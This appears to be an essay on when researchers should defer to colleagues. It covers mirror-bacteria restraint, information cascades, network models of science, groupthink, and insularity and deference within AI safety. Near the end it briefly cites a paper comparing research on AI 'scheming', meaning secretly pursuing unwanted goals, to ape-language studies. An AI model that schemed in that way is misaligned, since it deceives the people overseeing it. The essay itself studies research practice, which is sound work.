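The signatories' backgrounds make the warning more credible. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included researchers who had received a US government grant in 2019 to design mirror cells. Two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. Adamala and colleagues say most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Some of the signatories call themselves "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who rarely call for bans in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses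 Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. A warning is stronger evidence than an ordinary objection when it comes from people who seldom raise alarms and who give up their own project by raising this one.

Still, the 38 signatories analysed the risks together, so their judgments were not independent, and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. One critic was Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. He also questioned the value of raising an alarm so long before any threat.

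### Which research should stop?

Adamala and colleagues wanted to bar research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules, and wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

Ting Zhu, a biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thought the discussion had moved too quickly towards limits on basic research. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that a ban on creating dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial". But he thought a moratorium on mirror-image molecular biology would be premature, because mirror organisms are far beyond present technology. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror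 version of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, and was still years from finishing. Meanwhile, researchers are developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible drugs, partly because they last longer in the body than ordinary ones.

Zhu instead proposed a checkpoint, with governments introducing stricter rules once somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He expected a mirror cell to be so much harder to make that there would still be time to act. This would keep the benefits of the research for longer than an immediate moratorium, but it depends on his estimate of the gap between the two achievements and on governments acting within it.

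Much of the remaining disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Zhu expects one to speed up drug discovery greatly, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he would prefer that nobody make one. He could accept its use outside cells, as long as nobody ever put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

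The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports Ellington's suggestion, from a US workshop in September 2025, that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. So someone who doubted the danger of mirror bacteria could still see a reason to stop at an earlier step. Other participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

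The question also remained open for some who signed the warning. *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs both signed it, then joined John Evans and two others in arguing for "a clear, practicable line".

By February 2026, several US funders had refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Ireland reports that no major scientific body had yet imposed one. Fady was disappointed because he thought everyone could at least agree to rule out research that leads directly to mirror life, even while they argued about the ribosome.

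Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on what people can learn during it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a 2026 paper, quotes a note from a UK government meeting: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". If that were true of all the important risks, waiting would never settle the dispute. But *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria for microbiologists, suggests a safe indirect test in which researchers grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, creating the same mismatch a mirror bacterium would face in nature. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has listed other low-risk experiments, and he wants scientists to test next whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria.

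### Broad agreement is different from a veto

A majority vote of the people involved would probably have stopped work on mirror bacteria, so the case does little to show that one colleague's serious objection should be enough. The signatories of the warning do not believe that anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so they are not blocking a project that most of their colleagues support. In the model with five judges, the odds are 243 to 1 that a project is harmful if all five object, but 27 to 1 that it is good if one objects and four approve. Under a veto, the group stops in both cases.

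The signatories also published a 299-page technical report that critics could examine. They specified which research should stop and which should continue, and said they would reconsider given compelling evidence that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. A researcher who holds back a draft because of one worried email usually has no such report and may not know what evidence would change the objector's mind.

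But broad agreement does not bind people who reject it. Supporters of the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined bad actor once the technology exists. This is the unilateralist's curse with the added threat of people who don't care about the common good, and it is a reason to turn the agreement into law.

Nearly all the experts agree about mirror bacteria, but there is no such agreement about the mirror ribosome. If the field stopped at the earliest point any expert objected to, the most cautious expert would decide for everyone.

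## What does a field lose when researchers follow one another's judgment?

When a researcher acts on her own evidence, her colleagues can learn something from what she does. If she only follows someone else, they learn nothing new, although they may think one more person has examined the question and agreed. A whole field can come to agree in this way because of what two or three people saw.

### Information cascades

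In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everybody reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. In its basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why.

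Suppose researchers take turns deciding whether to use a new method for finding hidden faults in AI models. The method is equally likely to work or not, and each researcher runs a private test that is right two times in three. Ana goes first and follows her test result. Ben goes second and can work out her result from her choice. He makes the same choice if his test agrees with hers and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the two results then cancel out.

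Suppose Ana and Ben have both adopted the method, and Chloe's test comes out against it. Chloe knows that Ana's test was favourable and that Ben's probably was too, so adopting is still the better bet, and she adopts it. Dev, who comes next, knows she would have done so whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he and everyone after him adopt the method too. If Ana and Ben had both rejected the method, everyone after them would have rejected it. If one had adopted it and the other had rejected it, Chloe would have had only her own test to go on, as Ana did.

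To find how often this goes wrong, write *p* for the probability that a test is right, and suppose the method works. Ana and Ben both adopt it with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which is 5/9 when *p* is 2/3. They both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, which is 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two people. The chance that the field eventually settles on the right answer is therefore

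(5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7,

or 71%. It settles on the wrong answer the other 29% of the time, however many researchers come later. If the tests were right 75% of the time, the figure would be 19%, and at 90% it would still be 6%.

A researcher who relied only on her own test would be right 67% of the time, so watching all her predecessors helps her very little. If fifteen researchers pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be right 91% of the time, and 101 researchers would be right over 99.9% of the time. A cascade falls short of this accuracy because most of the researchers' test results stay private.

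After Ana and Ben adopt the method, the odds that it works are 2.5 to 1, and they stay the same after a hundred more people adopt it. A single unfavourable published test could upset this agreement. It would lower the odds to 1.25 to 1, and the next researcher's own result would again decide what she did.

A norm of deference makes wrong cascades more likely, because it affects what people do when they are undecided. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that allows undecided people to follow their own evidence more or less often. With tests that are right two times in three, the results are:

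| What an undecided researcher does | Chance that the field settles on the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Follows her own test | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 71% |
| Follows the person before her | 67% |

In the last row everybody copies Ana, so the field is right exactly as often as she is. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone who slightly overrates her own evidence can help everyone after her, because her choice reveals what she saw.

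Deferring to a better-informed colleague can also make a field less accurate. If Ana's test is right 68% of the time and everybody else's 67%, Ben and all the others should always follow her. The field will then be right 68% of the time, compared with 71% if Ana were no better than the rest. According to the 2021 review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this kind of influence.

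Cascades usually depend on people having only a few options. When people can choose from a continuous range, even a small difference in evidence usually changes what they do, and others can learn from the change. A researcher who tells her colleagues that she is 60% confident in a method gives them more information than one who only adopts it. But cascades can form even with a continuous range of choices, as in economist Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model, where people search for one correct point on a line and gain nothing from a near miss. Since an earlier person may have found the exact point, copying their choice is better than choosing a point close to it, and a whole group can settle on the wrong point.

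Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a paper that one journal after another rejects. A referee who knows about the earlier rejections should think less of the paper, and may reject it even if she likes it. Acceptances cannot build up this way, because the first one ends the process. If referees are right two times in three and toss a coin when undecided, 22% of good papers would be rejected by the first two journals, and after that no journal would accept them. If referees knew nothing about earlier rejections, researchers could keep submitting any paper, good or bad, until a journal accepted it.

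### Do people copy each other this much?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by asking groups of six to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one draw from the urn, then announced a guess in turn and earned money for being right. The draws pointed to the right urn two times in three, as the researchers' tests did. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

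Participants did not always follow a cascade, though. Goeree and colleagues report that those whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it.

A cascade has little time to collapse in a sequence of six people. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40. With 40 people, the theory predicts a lasting cascade almost every time, but one formed and held to the end in only 8 of 116 sequences. In the rest, cascades formed, broke and formed again, and most reversals went from the wrong answer to the right one. About 84% of the breaks came from people whose own draw contradicted the cascade, so later participants could learn something from the breaks.

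Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people were reasoning as cascade theory assumes. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than rational updating did.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants according to *The Wisdom Of Others*. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own information, they usually failed to do so. The average participant gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. The odds that Chloe's test is wrong are 1.25 to 1, so the average participant would probably have trusted it. Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs from the data, which might exaggerate how often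 people went wrong, but his result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally copy each other too readily.

In laboratory experiments on cascades, participants who relied too heavily on their own private information lost money, but their choices gave later participants more to learn from. This is one reason laboratory cascades tend to correct themselves. The participants also had no reputation to protect and no colleague who would blame them for disagreeing, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people behave under a norm of deference.

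Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites research on transplant patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had refused them. It also mentions doctors who adopted surgical fads and quack treatments because they relied on what colleagues were doing. In a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, finance professionals followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. So the urn experiments do not show that expertise or high stakes protect people from copying mistakes.

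### Abandoning the better method too soon

Publishing every test result would prevent the cascade among Ana and her colleagues. But sharing evidence can cause a different problem when researchers' beliefs determine which evidence they collect. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to study this problem and concluded that a scientific community can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

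*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a group of doctors. An old drug works for half of patients. A new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. She gives her next batch of patients the new drug if her belief is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.

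Doctors learn something useful only when they use the new drug, because they already know how well the old one works. If every doctor's belief that the new drug is better falls below 0.5, they all return to the old drug and stop collecting evidence about the new one. In the model, nothing can then change their minds, even if the new drug is better.

In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In about 46% of 1,000-patient batches, the new drug would help fewer than half the patients and so look worse than the old one. If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. Bad results spread more slowly when each doctor hears from only two neighbours, so some doctors keep using the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

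Zollman compared groups of three to ten people arranged in different networks, including a ring, where each person has two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else. Groups with more connections settled faster but were less likely to settle on the better option.

In his 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his staining method did not show them. His result led most researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics anyway, and the authorities fined him. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right for most ulcers. Zollman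 suggested that the bacterial explanation might have survived if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if each explanation had kept a few dogmatic defenders, though nobody can test this.

The 2010 model gave doctors a wider range of possible beliefs about the new drug. Groups again did better if their members held different opinions for a while, either because they had few contacts or because they began with strong views that were hard to shift. Groups with both features did worse than groups with only one, because their members stuck to their positions for too long. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman says diversity should last long enough that people "do not discard theories too quickly", but not so long that they cannot agree.

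### How far does Zollman's result reach?

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with many more settings, varying the better drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials in a batch from 1 to 6,000, and the group's size from 4 to 100. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Fewer connections between researchers helped only when the problem was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches and almost no difference between the drugs, and otherwise only slowed everyone down.

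This is because misleading results become rarer as the difference between the drugs grows. If the new drug worked 55% of the time, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 patients would make it look worse than the old one, so the doctors could share everything with little risk. Larger batches also make misleading results rarer, so a field worried about noise can often collect more data instead of restricting who sees the results.

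Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a related conclusion with a different model, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. Both diversity and learning from others helped only when the problem was difficult enough. Other simulations suggest that groups whose members pick at random among the solutions better than their own can outperform groups whose members all copy the best one, because the random choice keeps members from all settling on the same solution.

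The case for pursuing several ideas at once is therefore stronger than the case for keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results. A small field with noisy evidence is closer to the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears, but nobody can place a real field in the model precisely enough to say how many connections its researchers should have.

### Dividing researchers between rival ideas

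A field can keep studying several ideas, without secrecy or stubbornness, if researchers divide the work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its members between a more promising approach and a less promising one. Even if everyone agrees which approach is more promising, it may be a mistake for everyone to work on it.

Imagine ten researchers with two approaches to a problem. If all ten work on the stronger approach, it has a 60% chance of success. With eight it has a 57% chance, because the last two people add little. Those two could instead give the weaker approach a 20% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

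1 − 0.43 × 0.80 = 66%.

The group does better by putting two people on an approach that all ten consider inferior.

If each researcher considers only which approach is more likely to work, all ten will choose the stronger one. Kitcher argued that less noble motives can produce a better division. If eight researchers work on the stronger approach and two on the weaker, and the credit for a solution goes to whoever finds it, each of the eight has about a 7% chance of earning it and each of the two has a 10% chance, so ambition gives people a reason to work where there is less competition.

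This is nearly the reverse of deferring in action but not in belief. The two researchers accept their colleagues' judgment that the other approach is better, but they keep working on the weaker one. A norm of doing what most of the field considers best would move them off it, even though nobody had misjudged its chances.

Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks (2011) proved a more general result in *The Independence Thesis*. In problems like the doctors' choice between drugs, good rules for individuals can differ from those for groups. A group whose members each learn rationally can fail to find the best option, and a group can succeed even though its members would fail alone.

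A researcher who will study only her favourite method can never discover on her own that another is better. But if each method has one such researcher, and they all share their results, the group can compare all the methods. Zollman's doctors each make a sensible choice, giving patients the drug that looks better on the evidence so far, but together they may abandon the drug that really is better. So a researcher who persists with an unpopular idea may be reasoning badly and still help the field, but only if she produces evidence and somebody eventually acts on it.

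### When the experiment is the disputed act

Deferring in action but not in belief seems to avoid many of these losses. In the earlier publication example, the fifth researcher holds back her draft but keeps testing the interpretability method on her own models. In six months she may be able to show her colleagues that they were too worried, or discover that they were right.

She still has to tell people that she disagrees. Otherwise, anyone who sees that all five have kept the method private may take this as five independent judgments against publishing it, which is how a cascade starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a group that sees only its members' actions with one that also sees their private signals. In the second group, even people who go along with the majority add their evidence to what the group knows, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change what everyone does.

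The advice fails when colleagues object to the research itself. Experiments are actions, so complying means not running them. The researcher may still believe that the method is safe and useful, just as one of Zollman's doctors may privately hope that the new drug is better, but neither can find out without a test. The objector cannot find out either, because a blocked project cannot produce the evidence that could have shown the objection to be wrong.

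A group that often blocks projects will therefore get a distorted picture of its own judgment. Suppose the five researchers who could each veto a project review 100 proposals, half worth +1 and half worth −1. About 21 good projects and almost no harmful ones go ahead, so the record of completed projects looks excellent. Of the 79 projects the group stops, about 29 would have done good, but nobody knows which. If a harmful project goes ahead, the group will see the damage and may become stricter, but nothing comparable would prompt it to become more lenient.

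If one laboratory forgoes an experiment, another may run it, or a related project may settle the same question. The loss is greatest when the whole field follows the same norm, because then no one is left to produce the result.

A small test can avoid the problem. For example, a project might be equally likely to bring a benefit of 1 or a harm of 5. Going ahead would lose 2 on average, so stopping it is reasonable on present evidence. But a pilot a fiftieth of the size might correctly show whether the project is good nine times in ten. Running the pilot, and continuing only if the result is favourable, would then gain 0.16 on average after counting the pilot's own expected harm, so the objection justifies blocking the full project but not the pilot.

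In much research, people can investigate an idea without taking large or irreversible steps. They can analyse it on paper, try a technique on a small model or repeat an experiment with harmless materials. In such cases a field can expect researchers to defer on those steps and still leave them free to investigate. The proposal to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients is one example.

In other research, even a small test could do the full harm. One living mirror bacterium might be enough if it could escape and multiply. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A small pilot limits the harm only if its effects stay small, which is not true of things that reproduce or of information that people can copy.

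When even the test is too dangerous, it may be right to go without the evidence. But the group should then remember that it has not confirmed the objection. Ten years without an accident would not support it, because the group would expect the same record whether the blocked experiment was deadly or harmless.

Bostrom and colleagues admit in their 2013 working paper that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun. They also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them.

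Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations. People may remember the successful mavericks and forget the failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, since many separate bets on science were in effect one large bet that science would turn out well. Or scholars may once have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, removing the curse while leaving the deference would have made things worse. They suspect that scientists are less deferential now, because they win prizes for originality, so the curse may matter more than it did in Galileo's time. That is a guess about how researchers behave, and it may not hold in every field.

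### What independent work costs

Independent work takes people and money. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to settle on an answer. For the doctors, that delay means more patients get the worse drug while the evidence slowly spreads. A stubborn doctor who keeps prescribing the new drug may save a good treatment or, if the drug is the worse one, harm her patients, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

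Researchers who do not follow each other's work may also repeat it. Some repetition is valuable. If an experiment misses a real effect 20% of the time, two independent experiments will both miss it 4% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.8% of the time. A fourth adds little, and a tenth adds almost nothing. But if every experiment has the same flaw, even the second adds nothing. Another thousand stomach samples prepared with Palmer's stain would probably have confirmed his mistake.

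Besides wasting the time spent on them, misguided projects do other harm, such as creating work for whoever has to undo them. Bostrom and colleagues add that two sides who disagree can waste resources working against each other. A field that encourages everyone to follow their own judgment will have more of these disputes.

These drawbacks are a reason to limit how many people pursue an unpopular idea, rather than to stop everyone from pursuing it. In the example with ten researchers, moving two people to the weaker approach lowers the stronger one's chance of success by only three percentage points. If five people moved, or if the ten scattered across ten weak ideas, the field could easily lose more than it gained.

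The case for independent judgment is weaker when a test is itself dangerous, because the unilateralist's curse gets worse as more teams decide for themselves whether to run it. The field may then learn more safely from one carefully supervised experiment whose results everyone can examine.

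## Do AI safety researchers defer too much, and is it groupthink?

A field needs some people to keep testing ideas that most of their colleagues reject, so it matters whether its researchers judge for themselves. Critics inside and outside AI safety think too many of its researchers defer to others instead, and some call the result groupthink. Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is more specific than the everyday use of the word, which people often apply to any agreement they dislike.

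### Janis's theory

Janis wanted to explain why able, experienced advisers sometimes agree on disastrous plans. He set out his theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. According to EBSCO, his examples included the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he came to see as the best example. For comparison, he studied two decisions he thought had gone well: the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

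The main precondition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion became dangerous when the group was also cut off from outside advice, had members with similar backgrounds, lacked a routine for comparing options, or had a leader who announced a preferred answer early. Stress increases the danger, especially when members have recently failed at something or see no better plan than the leader's.

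Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and never question its morality. They explain away warnings and caricature their opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, take other people's silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the theory of groupthink predicts that an affected group will discuss only a few alternatives and ignore new information about the risks of its choice. The group will also make little use of experts and have no plan in case its choice goes wrong.

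The four researchers who oppose publishing the interpretability method would fit this description if the most senior had opened the meeting by calling publication reckless, two others who liked the method had then said nothing, and nobody had consulted an outsider. Their agreement alone would not be enough.

### How well has the theory survived?

Janis relied on case studies, and he chose most of them because they had ended badly. People who know that a plan failed can usually find a doubt that someone kept quiet about, but plans that worked may have had just as many unspoken doubts. The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis are more informative because many of the same advisers to Kennedy took part in both. He changed the way they worked after the Bay of Pigs, and during the missile crisis he sometimes stayed away so that they would speak freely. This suggests that how a group runs its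 discussions matters more than how close its members are.

Researchers were slow to test the theory. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink between 1972 and 1998. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical and laboratory work and concluded that the theory had "considerable heuristic value". This means that it had been a good source of research ideas, which is a much weaker claim than that the evidence had confirmed it.

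In one early experiment on groupthink, Matie Flowers (1977) had some leaders state their own solution first and others invite suggestions. Groups with the more directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. How well the members knew each other made no clear difference, although the theory of groupthink held that cohesion was the main cause.

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) traced how researchers had responded to the mixed evidence. In Turner and Pratkanis's earlier experiments, groups did worst when members both shared an identity and had reason to fear that failure would make the group look bad. Cohesion may therefore do harm mainly when a group feels threatened. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposed another mechanism, a "runaway norm", in which members keep going further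 in whatever direction the group admires.

A later review, Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. The Psychologist notes that people have also used the word "groupthink" in at least four senses, which adds to the confusion.

The parts of groupthink theory about directive leaders and poor procedure have better support than the theory as a whole. Nobody can diagnose groupthink by counting symptoms, and a close-knit group that shows several symptoms may still be right.

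### Telling groupthink from justified agreement

Good arguments also make people agree. Suppose all five researchers in a meeting say that publication would be harmful. This might happen 90% of the time when people are hiding their doubts, and 60% of the time when they have honestly reached the same view. Their unanimity would then raise the odds of groupthink by a factor of only 1.5.

An anonymous poll on the day before the meeting would be more useful. If two of the five had favoured publication, and nobody offered a new argument in the meeting, conformity would become the likelier explanation. Several other checks could also separate the two:

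| What to check | If good arguments produced the agreement | If groupthink produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private views before discussion | Match the public ones, or changed for a reason people can give | Often differ from the public ones |
| The case against the group's view | Members can state it well and answer it | Members know only a weak version |
| Informed outsiders | Mostly reach the same conclusion | Often reach a different one |
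| New contrary evidence | Changes some minds | Members explain it away |

No single check is decisive. Outsiders might disagree because they know less, for example.

An information cascade can also lead a field to the wrong conclusion without any groupthink. People in a cascade need to see better evidence, rather than the safe way to object that someone afraid to disagree needs.

### What 17 experts said

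The most direct testimony about AI safety comes from *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI and based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about big mistakes that the AI safety community had made or was still making, four said that many people in the movement do not think enough for themselves, and eight said that the movement was too insular.

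Ole Jorgensen thought there were "probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of a few thinkers. The report names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom among the few people whose views others adopt. If they are wrong, everyone who follows them will be wrong too. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that this had become more worrying now that the movement had a major voice in AI policy. Daniel Filan disliked hearing newcomers ask for the "community-approved way" of doing things.

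Of the eight who complained of insularity, two thought AI safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who study present harms such as racism in AI systems. Others wanted more contact with universities or the social sciences, or less jargon. Holly Elmore suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work with those who already saw things their way.

Ajeya Cotra criticised secrecy, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded. MIRI had withheld results partly for fear of helping developers build more capable AI, the same risk that the five researchers in the example disagree about. She argued that secret research gets little criticism from people with other perspectives, so its quality is likely to suffer. A norm of withholding risky work can therefore make a field more insular even if every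 decision to withhold is sensible.

The interviews can't show how common deference is. The interviewer chose people for their seniority, their diversity of opinion and how easy they were to reach. People with unusual opinions may be more likely to complain of conformity. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many participants criticised it, and all the participants already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the other 13 did not necessarily disagree with the four. Even in a random sample, four out of 17 would be consistent with a true share from 7% to 50%.

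### Deference about AI timelines

People in AI safety often ask each other about their "timelines", meaning when they expect AI to reach some level of ability, such as matching humans at most work. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of those who answered had worked out their own view. Everyone might then be treating everyone else's answers as separate evidence when those answers all came from the same ten or so people.

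Suppose 100 people each estimate the date of some milestone, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 years. The error of their average has a standard deviation of only one year. If the 100 people are instead repeating the estimates of just ten people, each equally often, the standard deviation is 3.2 years. If half of them repeat one person's estimate and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, it is 5.3 years. A listener who doesn't know about the copying will be far too confident in the average.

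Clarke and a co-author, McCaffary, then asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whose views on AI timelines they relied on most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users from October 2022. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose "bio anchors" framework is a method of forecasting AI by comparison with biological brains. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers.

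These results partly fit Clarke's suspicion. A few people had a lot of influence, and they were not all independent of each other. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. But respondents also said they relied heavily on their own judgment. This community respects people who have their own views, which may have affected both who volunteered to answer and what they said. The survey also let respondents decide how much thought they had to give a borrowed view before it counted as independent.

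The survey describes 2022, before ChatGPT, and there seems to be no later survey that asks the same question. When people repeat each other's forecasts, they can also lose the uncertainty in them. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195, so someone who defers to him by quoting a single year leaves out most of what he believes.

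### An insular field

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 essay in Transformer, describes a field that has built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish, largely outside universities. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and friends, and some live with or date each other. Much of their money comes from donors connected with effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

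AI safety research meets several of Janis's preconditions for groupthink, including insulation and similar backgrounds. Many researchers also believe they have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe, which is very stressful. But Janis wrote about small groups with a leader and one decision to make, so his theory fits a single laboratory team or grant committee better than a whole field, where people who disagree can join another organisation.

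Transformer focuses particularly on peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Many AI safety researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally in AI alignment is not enough.

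David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Other answers were that they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Not publishing there gives strangers fewer chances to find the researchers' mistakes, though these answers don't mean that the researchers fear disagreement.

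Researchers in natural language processing similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their field's mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This wasted work is some of the clearest evidence in the essay that insularity does damage, although the essay doesn't estimate how much.

The essay also cites *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper in which Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing unwanted goals, with studies of ape language from the 1970s. The ape researchers had read too much into what their animals did. Summerfield and colleagues noted that most of the papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. *Lessons from a Chimp* warns of "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". That warning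 could be right even if scheming is real.

Peer review has problems of its own. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, and that machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before peer review. Discussion on LessWrong can be faster and more detailed than a journal's review, but it depends on who reads the site. Krueger has said that some established academics think its users are confident about things they know little about.

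### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp say they faced active pressure. They study existential risks, which are threats that could destroy humanity or its future, and their field shares many people and funders with AI safety. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2022) argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. In a later version, they criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by values that most people do not hold.

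Cremer and Kemp released the paper in December 2021 with an account of how colleagues had treated it. They wrote that some people in the field had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Kemp said that researchers had to "speak that language" to rise in the field.

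If their account is accurate, it describes two of Janis's symptoms, pressure on dissenters and attempts to keep criticism out of view. But it comes from one side. A colleague who advised against publishing may have thought the paper was wrong or badly argued, and outsiders cannot check because the account does not name the people involved. The pressure also did not stop the paper, which came out, drew a great deal of attention and appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

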